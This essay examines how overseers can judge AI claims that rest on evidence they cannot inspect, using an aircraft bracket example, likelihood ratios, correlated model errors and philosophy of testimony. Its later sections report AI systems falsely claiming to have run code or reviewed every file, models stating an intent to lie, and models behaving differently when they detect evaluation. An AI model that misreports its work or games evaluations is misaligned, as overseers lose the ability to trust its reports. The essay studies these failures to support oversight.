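# Overseeing AI systems that justify conclusions with evidence the overseer cannot access

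## What it means for evidence to be out of the overseer's reach

AI systems now read documents, run calculations and operate tools on people's behalf, and then report a conclusion. The overseer is the person or body that has to decide whether to accept that conclusion, such as a user, a company's safety team, a regulator or a court. Often the overseer can check the conclusion by looking at whatever the AI looked at. In other cases the AI cites a file that the overseer has no right to open, a computation that no person could follow, or a tool's output that reached only the AI. Hidden evidence is evidence that an AI system cites for a claim and that the overseer cannot inspect. The overseer still has to decide whether to accept claims based on hidden evidence, and it isn't sensible to accept them all or to reject them all.

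The problem overlaps with what AI researchers call scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that can do more than the supervisor can check. The usual definition, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, refers to systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. They also ran an early experiment using tasks that specialists could do but that neither unaided laypeople nor the AI models of the day could. People who discussed the questions with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common ideas for extending oversight, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other, but cautions that they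 might not scale to superhuman systems. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, quantified this concern by modelling chains in which a trusted system supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. When the stronger system was 400 Elo points ahead (in chess, the stronger player would take about ten points for every one the weaker takes), oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

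Scalable oversight concerns a gap in ability, but evidence can be hidden from an overseer without such a gap. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that COMPAS, a statistical tool some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, predicts no better than untrained volunteers. Courts still could not examine its method because the vendor held it as a trade secret. Conversely, an overseer may have every document but lack the skill to understand them.

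### An aircraft part

Suppose an airworthiness inspector has to decide whether a bracket that holds an engine to a wing may go into service. The inspector asks an AI system, which answers that the bracket is safe. It could give any of three grounds:

- (a) the maker's confidential files show no defect;
- (b) its own stress analysis shows that the bracket will hold;
- (c) a test rig that it called returned a pass.

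Evidence can't show that something is safe until "safe" is defined. *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as a structure's ability to support limit loads, the highest expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate loads, which add a safety factor, without failing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks companies to be similarly specific in claims about their AI systems. Zhao calls a claim auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" leaves these details out, so it isn't auditable, whatever the logs contain.

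Aviation regulators already do not accept ground (b) alone from human engineers. Finite element modelling software divides a structure into small pieces and computes the stress in each. The FAA considers this method reliable for complex modern aircraft only when full-scale tests validate it. The US rule for transport helicopters, the eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, also allows structural analysis only where experience with similar structures has shown the method to be reliable. There is no obvious reason to hold an AI's stress analysis to a lower standard, especially when only the AI has seen it.

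### Why the inspector cannot look

The maker's files are secret. The inspector could read them easily, and only the maker's refusal prevents it, so an audit right, a court order or a change in the law would solve the problem. Rost puts COMPAS in this class because any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool if given access.

Evidence that nobody recorded is a harder case. Suppose the rig in (c) returned the word "pass" and kept no load readings. Permission to see the readings would not help the inspector, because there are none, and Zhao observes that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded there. In Zhao's worked example, the approval of one email would have appeared in a server log that the firm lost during a storage migration, so the auditor cannot determine whether anyone approved it, however much effort they spend. The inspector can pay for a second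 test of the bracket. That yields new evidence about the bracket, which may be all the inspector wants, but it does not show what the rig did the first time, or therefore whether the AI reported it correctly.

The AI might instead hand over everything, but the inspector might be unable to follow it. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives the standard terms for this. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know every element relevant to justifying its result. More time can fix this unless the process is essentially opaque, meaning that the person, given their nature, could never know all those elements. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to reproduce or understand. A detailed stress analysis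 is one such simulation. Engineers use these analyses anyway, and test the output against real structures.

Reviewers can miss a fault in a record even when it is short enough to read. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who saw a detailed display of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish reviewers who slip from reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure. Adding reviewers can catch slips, but it does not make up for missing understanding.

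Evidence can also be inside the model. The AI may have judged the bracket without writing out any analysis, using patterns that training left in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Weights are not divided into reasons that a patient reader could follow one at a time, like the steps of a long proof. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that nobody may know which parts of such a system reflect human instructions and which it learned from data. An outside inspector would need more than permission to examine the weights. Rost argues that an evaluator with full access to weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what a model will do in use, because some models detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

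The simplest obstacle is cost, which a larger budget alone would remove. The inspector could in principle repeat the whole test programme, but tests to ultimate load often bend the specimen permanently, and the FAA calls proof by testing alone impractical in most cases.

| Obstacle | Would time help? | Would money help? | Would permission help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is secret | No, unless the secrecy lapses | Only by buying access | Yes |
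| Nobody recorded it | No | Only by producing new evidence | No |
| It is too long or hard to follow | Partly | Partly, through more or better reviewers | No |
| It lies inside the model | Only if research advances | Only if research advances | Necessary for outsiders, not sufficient |
| It costs too much to reproduce | Sometimes | Yes | No |

Removing one obstacle can also leave another in place. Disclosure rules, for example, address only access. A court might order the maker to open its files, and the inspector might then face two million pages. *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical account of opacity, treats opacity as two conditions on a justification, namely whether a person can access it and whether a person with access can survey it.

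### Three links between the evidence and the conclusion

An overseer who accepts the AI's claim assumes that the evidence exists, that it has the content the AI reports, and that it supports the conclusion. Any of these assumptions can be false while the other two look sound.

A forged record can describe evidence that does not exist. LexisNexis' *SFO secures prison sentence for aircraft engine parts fraud* describes how AOG Technics, a British parts trader, sold over 60,000 aircraft engine parts between 2019 and 2023 with forged certificates for releases that had never taken place. Its director doctored genuine certificates and invented employees, and the scheme collapsed only when the manufacturer Safran identified a fake. According to the German news report *Behörde lässt A220-Pylone überprüfen* (2026), the Canadian regulator ordered checks on the engine mountings of Airbus A220 jets in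 June 2026 because fasteners made from an unapproved titanium alloy might have come with falsified material records. An AI that reported such files word for word would pass on the false information.

The AI's report can also misstate what a genuine file says. The maker's inspector might have noted a hairline crack and judged it acceptable, and the AI might shorten this to "no defect". Researchers now measure how often AI systems misreport their sources and actions.

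Support is the easiest link to overlook, because a genuine document, correctly quoted, feels like proof. The FAA tells reviewers of structural tests to ask whether the loads and the test article were representative, how the rig was set up and what load levels it reached. A genuine pass at half the required load shows little about the bracket. In Zhao's example, a firm says that a person approves every external email, and the log contains a confirmation under an employee's account. But the firm's policy requires a grant from an authorization server, and that server's complete log contains none. The confirmation is authentic but does not establish the firm's claim. A tamper-evident log can help to show that a record existed and what it contained, but someone must still ask what follows from it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore separates what a system stored from the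 claims that the stored records can support.

In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) broke these links deliberately. Their AI agents reconfigured computer networks, and a gate then had to decide from a file of readings whether the job was complete. In nine files a reading came from the wrong router, in nine someone had substituted a record, and in nine the readings were genuine but predated a fault. A judge that looked only at the content of the readings accepted all 27. Fixed software rules that checked where and when each reading originated rejected all 27. In 18 of the 27 cases the network was working properly, so the claim was true even though the evidence for it was bad. A broken link removes a reason to believe the bracket is safe, but the bracket may still be safe.

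### How far a report should move the overseer

The inspector therefore needs a way to say how much the AI's word adds to what they believed before. The measure is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. It works on odds. If the inspector thinks the bracket 80% likely to be safe, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the report multiplies them:

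odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose the AI says "safe" for 95% of safe parts and for 40% of unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, about 2.4. The odds rise from 4 to 9.5, which is a probability of about 90%. If the AI says "safe" for only 5% of unsafe parts, the ratio is 19, the odds rise to 76, and the probability is about 99%. The same sum is easier to see with 1,000 parts, of which 800 are safe and 200 are not:

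| How often the AI says "safe" for an unsafe part | Likelihood ratio | Safe parts it calls safe | Unsafe parts it calls safe | Probability that a part it calls safe is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| 40% | about 2.4 | 760 | 80 | about 90% |
| 5% | 19 | 760 | 10 | about 99% |

The AI says "safe" equally often for safe parts in all three rows, and making it perfect on them would hardly help. If it said "safe" for 100% of safe parts and 40% of unsafe ones, the probability that a part it called safe was safe would still be only about 91%. The inspector needs to know how often the AI would say "safe" if the part were unsafe. In the middle row, the AI's "unsafe" verdict is more informative than its "safe" verdict. It lowers the probability that the part is safe from 80% to 25%, because the AI rarely calls a safe part unsafe.

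Zhang and colleagues came across a real instance of the top row in their network experiments. They gave two AI verifiers six sound evidence files and 24 altered ones, each with a visible defect such as an outdated snapshot or a summary presented as raw output. Both verifiers accepted all 30. Because they approved defective files as often as sound ones, their approval carried no information about whether a file was sound. The files came from only six tasks and neither verifier was a frontier model, so the result does not give a rate for AI verifiers in general, but it does show that an overseer cannot assume a ratio above 1 just because an AI has checked the evidence.

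The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. The inspector can build a track record by giving the AI many parts whose condition is independently known, including plenty of unsafe ones, and counting how often it presents safe and unsafe parts as safe. The 40% in the example covers every way in which a link can break, from forged files to misquotation to unrepresentative tests, so the trial has to include all of them. It also has to resemble real use, and it will overstate the ratio if the model recognises the trial and behaves better during it. The inspector can also design a check that a false claim must sometimes fail. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule that an AI says is free of conflicts. If an organizer draws one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it correctly against fixed records, a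 schedule with a conflict fails with a probability of at least one divided by the number of requirements, whatever the AI answers. An explanation from the AI offers no such guarantee, and its likelihood ratio is near 1 if the AI could explain just as fluently why an unsafe bracket is safe.

Three grounds also don't necessarily amount to three pieces of evidence. Suppose the AI cites the files, the stress analysis and the rig, and each report carries a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If the reports' errors are independent, the ratios multiply and the probability that the bracket is safe reaches about 98%. If a single tendency to say "safe" produces all three reports, the second and third add nothing, and the inspector should stay at about 90%.

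## Believing on someone's word, and whether an AI's word counts

So far the inspector has treated the AI's "safe" like a reading from a gauge with a known error rate. People rarely treat each other that way. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to the station usually believes the answer without estimating how often strangers misdirect people. Philosophers call taking a speaker's word as a reason for belief "relying on testimony", and they disagree about what entitles the traveller to do it. If an AI's word deserves the trust that strangers get, the inspector can believe it until something looks wrong. Otherwise, the inspector should give it little weight until there is evidence about the AI itself.

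### Trust by default or trust on evidence

In *Of Miracles* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony has no authority of its own. We believe witnesses because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts, and our trust should rise and fall with that experience. It should fall when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they claim, hesitate, or insist too forcefully. A more unusual claim also needs a more reliable witness. The odds formula gives the same result, since a claim with low starting odds needs a high likelihood ratio to become probable. Philosophers now call Hume's position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary reasoning from observation.

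Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people are born with a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others tell them. Stand to Reason's *Are We Justified in Holding Beliefs Based on Testimony* quotes him calling truth "the natural issue of the mind". Reid added that if we believed only what we had examined, most of us could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what we hear. C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* (1992) revived this position, also attacked Hume's appeal to experience as support for testimony. Hardly anyone has checked more than a few reports in person, so most of that experience is other people's, and we know about it only because they told us. Anti-reductionists such as Reid and Coady therefore hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt.

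Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, concedes that nobody could confirm that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony, because children learn language and most of what they know by simple trust. But Fricker argues that the traveller doesn't need to confirm this, and needs grounds only for thinking that this stranger is sincere and competent on this subject. A speaker is competent if a claim they sincerely asserted would be true. Hearers must always watch for signs of insincerity or incompetence, though they often do so unconsciously. Unless they notice such signs, they may assume that a speaker is sincere, and is competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast, or a familiar object in front of them. On other subjects, hearers need to know something about the speaker's abilities.

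By this standard, a human stranger who says that the bracket is safe gets no default trust either, because stress analysis isn't something people nearly always get right. Fricker would let the inspector accept much simpler statements from a person, such as "I read the file this morning" or "the rig showed a pass", because they report recent events and plain perceptions. That permission doesn't extend to an AI, because Fricker bases it on common knowledge about people. There is no comparable common knowledge about whether AI systems report their own recent actions correctly, so someone has to measure how reliably they do.

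Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position in *Learning from Words* (2008). The speaker's statement must be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it, but that reason doesn't have to justify the belief by itself. Lackey also denies that speakers must believe what they say for hearers to learn from it. In her best-known example, a teacher who privately rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and the pupils learn something the teacher does not believe. If that is right, people could learn from an AI that has no beliefs, provided its statements were reliable and they had some reason to think so.

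### Believing an expert whose evidence one could not assess

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe a conclusion without being able to assess the evidence for it, because the layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. Hardwig, for example, believes that relativity physics is correct but lacks the mathematics to read the books that support it. Overseers might object that they should accept only conclusions whose evidence they can assess, but Hardwig argues that nobody could live by that rule.

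Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Mathematicians who accept a computer-assisted proof too long to read are in a similar position.

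Hardwig permits this only if the chain of people who trust each other ends with someone who has the evidence. The other people in the chain add nothing to the case for the claim. If an AI summarises a test report and a second AI endorses the summary, the inspector still has one test report. Hardwig also denies that the layperson's reasons are evidence for the claim, though he grants in a footnote that others may use the word "evidence" differently. By the likelihood ratio, an expert's word does count as evidence, but it is still a mistake to count one source twice.

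Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts rather than make up their own minds. They may refuse if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly and will detect a colleague's bias. The 99 physicists could check each other in this way. A few of them drafted the paper, the others corrected it, and the team met to argue about the analysis. When only the AI saw the rig's output, nobody else can check its analysis as the physicists checked each other's. Hardwig's case for deference is therefore much weaker for hidden evidence than it first appears. The inspector may also be relying on more AI agents than they realise. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that AI agents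 increasingly rely on one another, and they ask for demonstrable competence and claims that others can test before people trust any of them.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Experts also disagree, and a layperson then has to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that can help:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
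- agreement from other apparent experts;
- the opinions of people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A layperson who cannot judge the premises of experts' arguments can still see which expert answers objections well, and treat that as evidence of who knows the subject. This assumes that people who argue well about a subject tend to know it. Language models weaken that assumption, because the same model can usually write a fluent case for either side. Debate experiments can test how far a rival AI's objections solve this problem.

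Credentials transfer better to AI models, whose nearest equivalents to a licence are scores on standard tests and reports from outside evaluators. But a score applies to one version of a model, which its developer may soon replace, while a licensed engineer will be much the same person next year. The inspector also has to trust the evaluators, and Hardwig notes that using other experts to check one expert only extends the inspector's dependence on experts.

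An AI can be biased even though it has no salary or reputation to protect. Its developer has income and a reputation at stake, and training can reward answers that users like. If the bracket's maker supplied the AI, the inspector has an obvious reason to be suspicious. In other cases the bias is harder to find, because no AI can be relied on to list everything its training rewarded.

Of the ways to judge whether to trust a source, checking its track record suits AI systems best. In Goldman's example, a layperson who could never predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Intelligence services grade secret sources partly on past accuracy for the same reason. An inspector can test an AI on 1,000 brackets whose condition is already known, then reword the questions and repeat the test, which no human consultant would agree to.

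### What agreement among models is worth

Agreement is the easiest of Goldman's five sources of evidence to obtain, since an overseer can ask nine models almost as easily as one. Goldman warns that it can be worthless. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. David Coady (not the Coady who wrote *Testimony*) replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that dependent opinions can sometimes add something.

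AI models fall between followers and strangers because their developers train them on much of the same text. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 parts are safe. Every model approves the same 760 safe parts, and each also approves 80 of the 200 unsafe ones. The models' mistakes on unsafe parts could be independent. Alternatively, half of those mistakes could come from a shared source, such as a wrong rule about fatigue in a textbook that every model learned from. In that case, all the models approve the same 40 unsafe parts, and each independently approves a quarter of the other 160.

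| Number of models that all say "safe" | Unsafe parts approved if mistakes are independent | Probability that an approved part is safe | Unsafe parts approved if half the mistakes are shared | Probability that an approved part is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90.5% | 80 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 32 | 96.0% | 50 | 93.8% |
| 3 | about 13 | 98.3% | about 42 | 94.7% |
| 9 | fewer than 1 | 99.99% | 40 | 95.0% |

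When the models share mistakes, the second model helps, as we would expect from David Coady's reply. The next seven together add little more than one percentage point, and even a million models could not get past 95%, because they all misjudge the same 40 parts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority answer of 100 people. The number of independent votes to which a panel is equivalent is

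effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found an r of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one.

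Some of these items were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may be a defensible reading that most of the 100 people did not choose. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when models had to pick the better of two answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Errors were more correlated among the more accurate models, so using more accurate models will not necessarily improve a panel.

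*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as causes. But those correlations overstate the models' dependence on each other, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

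It is less clear whether a panel beats its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched the panel or beat it by up to 6.5 percentage points. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels and reports that, by the same formula, they were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli needed the right answers to identify the best judge. An overseer without them may still prefer a panel, as protection against choosing a bad judge.

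Models trained independently can still share a mistake. If nine unrelated models read the same forged certificate, all nine would report that the bracket is certified. The inspector might catch the error by testing the bracket on a second rig, because that test relies on neither the certificate nor the models' training.

### Whether an AI's output is testimony at all

Some philosophers think that an AI's "safe" is an instrument reading and that comparing it to a witness's word is a mistake. On Ernest Sosa's account, a person may believe a thermometer if it is reliable and the person has some basis for assuming so, such as its past success or other people's word. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that such accounts were made for devices like fuel gauges, where the fuel level physically moves the needle. They offer little guidance on a machine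 that produces sentences, whose content also needs assessing. The theory of instruments is therefore incomplete, but the inspector can still count how often the sentence "the bracket is safe" turns out to be true.

Others see no important difference between an AI and a human speaker. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller once asked why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), Weng Hong defends AI testimony and considers a special category for it unnecessary.

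The usual definitions of testimony tend to rule out AI systems. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three common requirements: a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a responsible agent, and be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. The last requirement comes from Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance on a machine can only be disappointed. In her later work, Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but allows that passengers can go on believing them after learning that the voice is automated.

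Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that current language models cannot make assertions. On this account, asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to speak cooperatively. A cooperative speaker must have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the listener's goals properly into account and to act on them. Almotahari holds that current language models cannot have this disposition.

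Almotahari argues that language models lack discursive respect because we owe respect to those who show it to us in a conversation, and we don't owe it to language models. Readers who are unsure whether people owe AI systems anything will be equally unsure of the second premise. In any case, the conclusion is about the type of speech act, not reliability, and Almotahari suggests that language models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do.

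Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, for what people learn from machines that use language. Freiman (2024) calls the machine's side of this "AI-testimony". The output must state something that can be true or false, no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it must seem to the recipient like a human's. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman does not explain when technology-based beliefs are justified. Iizuka instead sorts beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. Someone who takes it at face value regards its source as a testifier, while someone who interprets it, as one reads a clock showing 1:55:06 as "about five to two", regards the source as an instrument. On this scheme, the inspector who multiplies odds is using the AI as an instrument, regardless of what the AI is.

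Iizuka also shows how a user can get good beliefs from a poor source. If an AI is right 60% of the time and a user correctly sorts true outputs from false ones 90% of the time, about 93% of the outputs that the user accepts are true:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

Hidden evidence undermines this filter. If the user can do no better than a coin toss, the same formula gives 60%, which is the AI's accuracy.

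Two other proposals avoid the dispute over definitions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) recommends modelling AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they are. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, asks for AI advisers to be credible as well as trustworthy. Trustworthiness in people involves goodwill, which AI systems lack, and a trustworthy adviser considers everything relevant to a person's good. A credible adviser only has to be knowledgeable and truthful. For Löschke, a truthful AI must not nudge users towards a particular action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise it lacks. This suits the inspector, who needs information about a bracket and doesn't need goodwill. Löschke also holds that an AI's advice should join a person's other reasons and not replace them, whereas Hardwig would often have a layperson defer to a human expert over their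 own judgement. Combining a likelihood ratio with prior odds follows Löschke's advice.

### The argument from accountability

The name for an AI's output matters less than whether the inspector may believe it by default. One argument against doing so starts from the fact that human speakers can suffer for saying false things. Hume thought that we would never trust human testimony if people were not "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood", among other qualities. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Freiman reports, notes that when a computer gives false information we blame its programmer or its user, and never the computer. The argument runs:

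1. A hearer may trust a speaker by default only if the speaker is accountable for saying false things.
2. AI systems are not accountable.
3. So a hearer may not trust an AI system by default.
4. Without default trust, a speaker's word needs a track record before it counts.
5. So an AI system's word needs a track record before it counts.

Premise 1 is too strong. Parents believe a small child who says where it hurts, and the traveller believes a stranger they will never see again. Hume names memory and an inclination to truth alongside shame. Fricker thinks default trust holds because people are nearly always right about certain things, whatever the reason. A better premise would be that default trust requires some reason to think speakers of this kind are usually right about this kind of thing. Reid would reject even that, since he thought trust needed no such support. But he paired our tendency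 to believe with a natural human tendency to tell the truth, and an AI does not have human nature.

Defenders of AI testimony can dispute premise 2 by pointing out that the companies behind the systems can lose customers and lawsuits. Training also works somewhat like shame, making a model less likely to repeat answers that graders marked as false. Both deterrents work only if someone notices the falsehood. A grader who cannot open the maker's files may reward a convincing false summary of them, and the company faces no penalty for an error that nobody discovers. Human testimony has the same weakness. Hume would fully trust only witnesses who described public events in a place where any falsehood would come to light. An engineer who was the only person to see the rig's output is accountable in principle but has little reason to fear being caught.

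Fricker supplies an objection to premise 4. An explanation of why a speaker said this particular thing is better evidence than their track record, and should override it. The engineer's twenty years of honest reports count for less once the inspector learns that the maker has just paid the engineer. For an AI, the equivalent would be an explanation of what computation produced the answer, or what its training rewarded, which researchers can so far provide only in part. Some claims can also be checked without any record of the speaker. The organiser who checks whether an AI's conference schedule meets a randomly chosen requirement learns something about the schedule even if the AI has never produced one before.

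With these corrections, the argument no longer relies on accountability, but most of its conclusion still holds. Everyday knowledge of people supports trusting their word by default. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI systems, so an AI's word needs other support. A track record is the most readily available, but an explanation of the answer or a direct check of the claim also works.

### Reliable without knowing why

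The philosopher Laurence BonJour devised a case that tests this conclusion. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against his power or the beliefs it gives him. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought it was irrational for Norman to believe this. The case is a problem for process reliabilism. In the simplest version described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

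Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman's version of the theory adds that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have stopped them from believing it. Norman arguably did have one, since he could have reflected that he had no reason to think himself clairvoyant. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects a range of existing replies and appeals instead to mechanisms that monitor our own beliefs. If they worked properly, they would make Norman suspicious of a belief with no apparent source. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, denies that we can separate Norman's point of view from his psychological processes as neatly as BonJour's case requires. *Spectrum Epistemology* offers a compromise in which a reliable process makes a belief rational to some degree without justifying it.

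The inspector does not have to settle whether Norman is justified. An AI that judges brackets from patterns in its weights may resemble Norman, but the inspector resembles someone who consults him. Someone who has checked 500 of Norman's statements and found 490 true has good reason to believe the next one, even if Norman himself has none. Someone who has checked nothing has no more reason to believe it than Norman does, however reliable he is. An overseer therefore needs evidence that the AI is reliable, but the AI doesn't need to understand why it is.

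Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar proposal for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*, which is also the source of the two-part account of opacity in the previous section. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a scientist may believe the result of a simulation that no one can follow step by step, provided the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification of the program and validation of its results against the world, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of similar simulations, and expert knowledge. Aviation regulators already ask for some of this evidence when they require physical tests of a stress model.

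Language models fit the scheme less well. An engineer can verify a stress program against the equations it is supposed to solve, but no equation states what a correct answer to an arbitrary question would be. Rewording the question shows whether an answer is stable, but an error repeated across textbooks can be stable too. So we mostly have to rely on the model's track record, which has to cover the right kind of claim. Hume defends an Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost, because nothing in the prince's experience resembled it. Similarly, an AI with an excellent record on aluminium brackets may have no relevant record on a new titanium alloy. The inspector can build one by breaking some titanium brackets to check the AI's claims. But if nobody can independently check even a sample of a certain kind of claim, the inspector cannot start a record for it.

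## Reports of sources read and actions taken

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how reliably AI systems report their own actions by comparing the reports with records of what the systems did.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 in April 2025. The model could not run code, but it told testers that it had, in one case claiming to have used a laptop.

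### Misreports, errors, omissions and lies

A report is the AI's account of its work. A record is a trace of that work made by something other than the AI, such as a log of its tool calls (the instructions a model issues to open a file or run a program). A misreport is a statement by the AI about its actions or results that the record contradicts or does not support.

Suppose the bracket maker's archive holds 240 files. If the AI opens 180 of them and tells the inspector, "I read all 240 files and found no defect," it misreports what it did. If it opens all 240 and repeats a wrong alloy name from one of them, it makes a factual error about the bracket but describes its own work correctly. If it opens 180 and says only "I found no defect," its statement is true but omits that it skipped 60 files, and the inspector would probably assume that it had read them all.

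A lie also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to want to mislead. A log of tool calls does not show what an AI believes. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* mentions experiments in which models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to lie and then did so, but describes this as rare. More often, models say false things that happen to make them look good, and nobody can tell whether they meant to mislead. Other false statements have no obvious purpose. For example, an AI that claims to have spent a weekend on documents it processed in under a minute gains nothing, and may just be saying what a person in its position would say.

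The inspector deciding about the bracket doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because 60 files are unread either way. The explanation matters more when the inspector relies on the AI's track record. An AI that misreports by accident should do so about as often in a test as in real use, while one that lies may do so only when it expects nobody to check.

### Files that no agent opened

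Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured misreports of this kind with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. In each of its five tasks, an AI agent must review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

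To leave the agents no excuse, the researchers made sure each collection was short enough for every proprietary model in the test to process at once, asked agents to say how they had scoped their review, and put no pressure on them to hide anything. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as "touched" if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. One such line from a 300-line file was enough, even if only a helper agent saw it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge then compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of touched files.

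| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%.

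Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, so the false claim did not cause the misses. Many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to spot. But a false claim of completeness, unlike an admission, does not warn the user that defects may remain.

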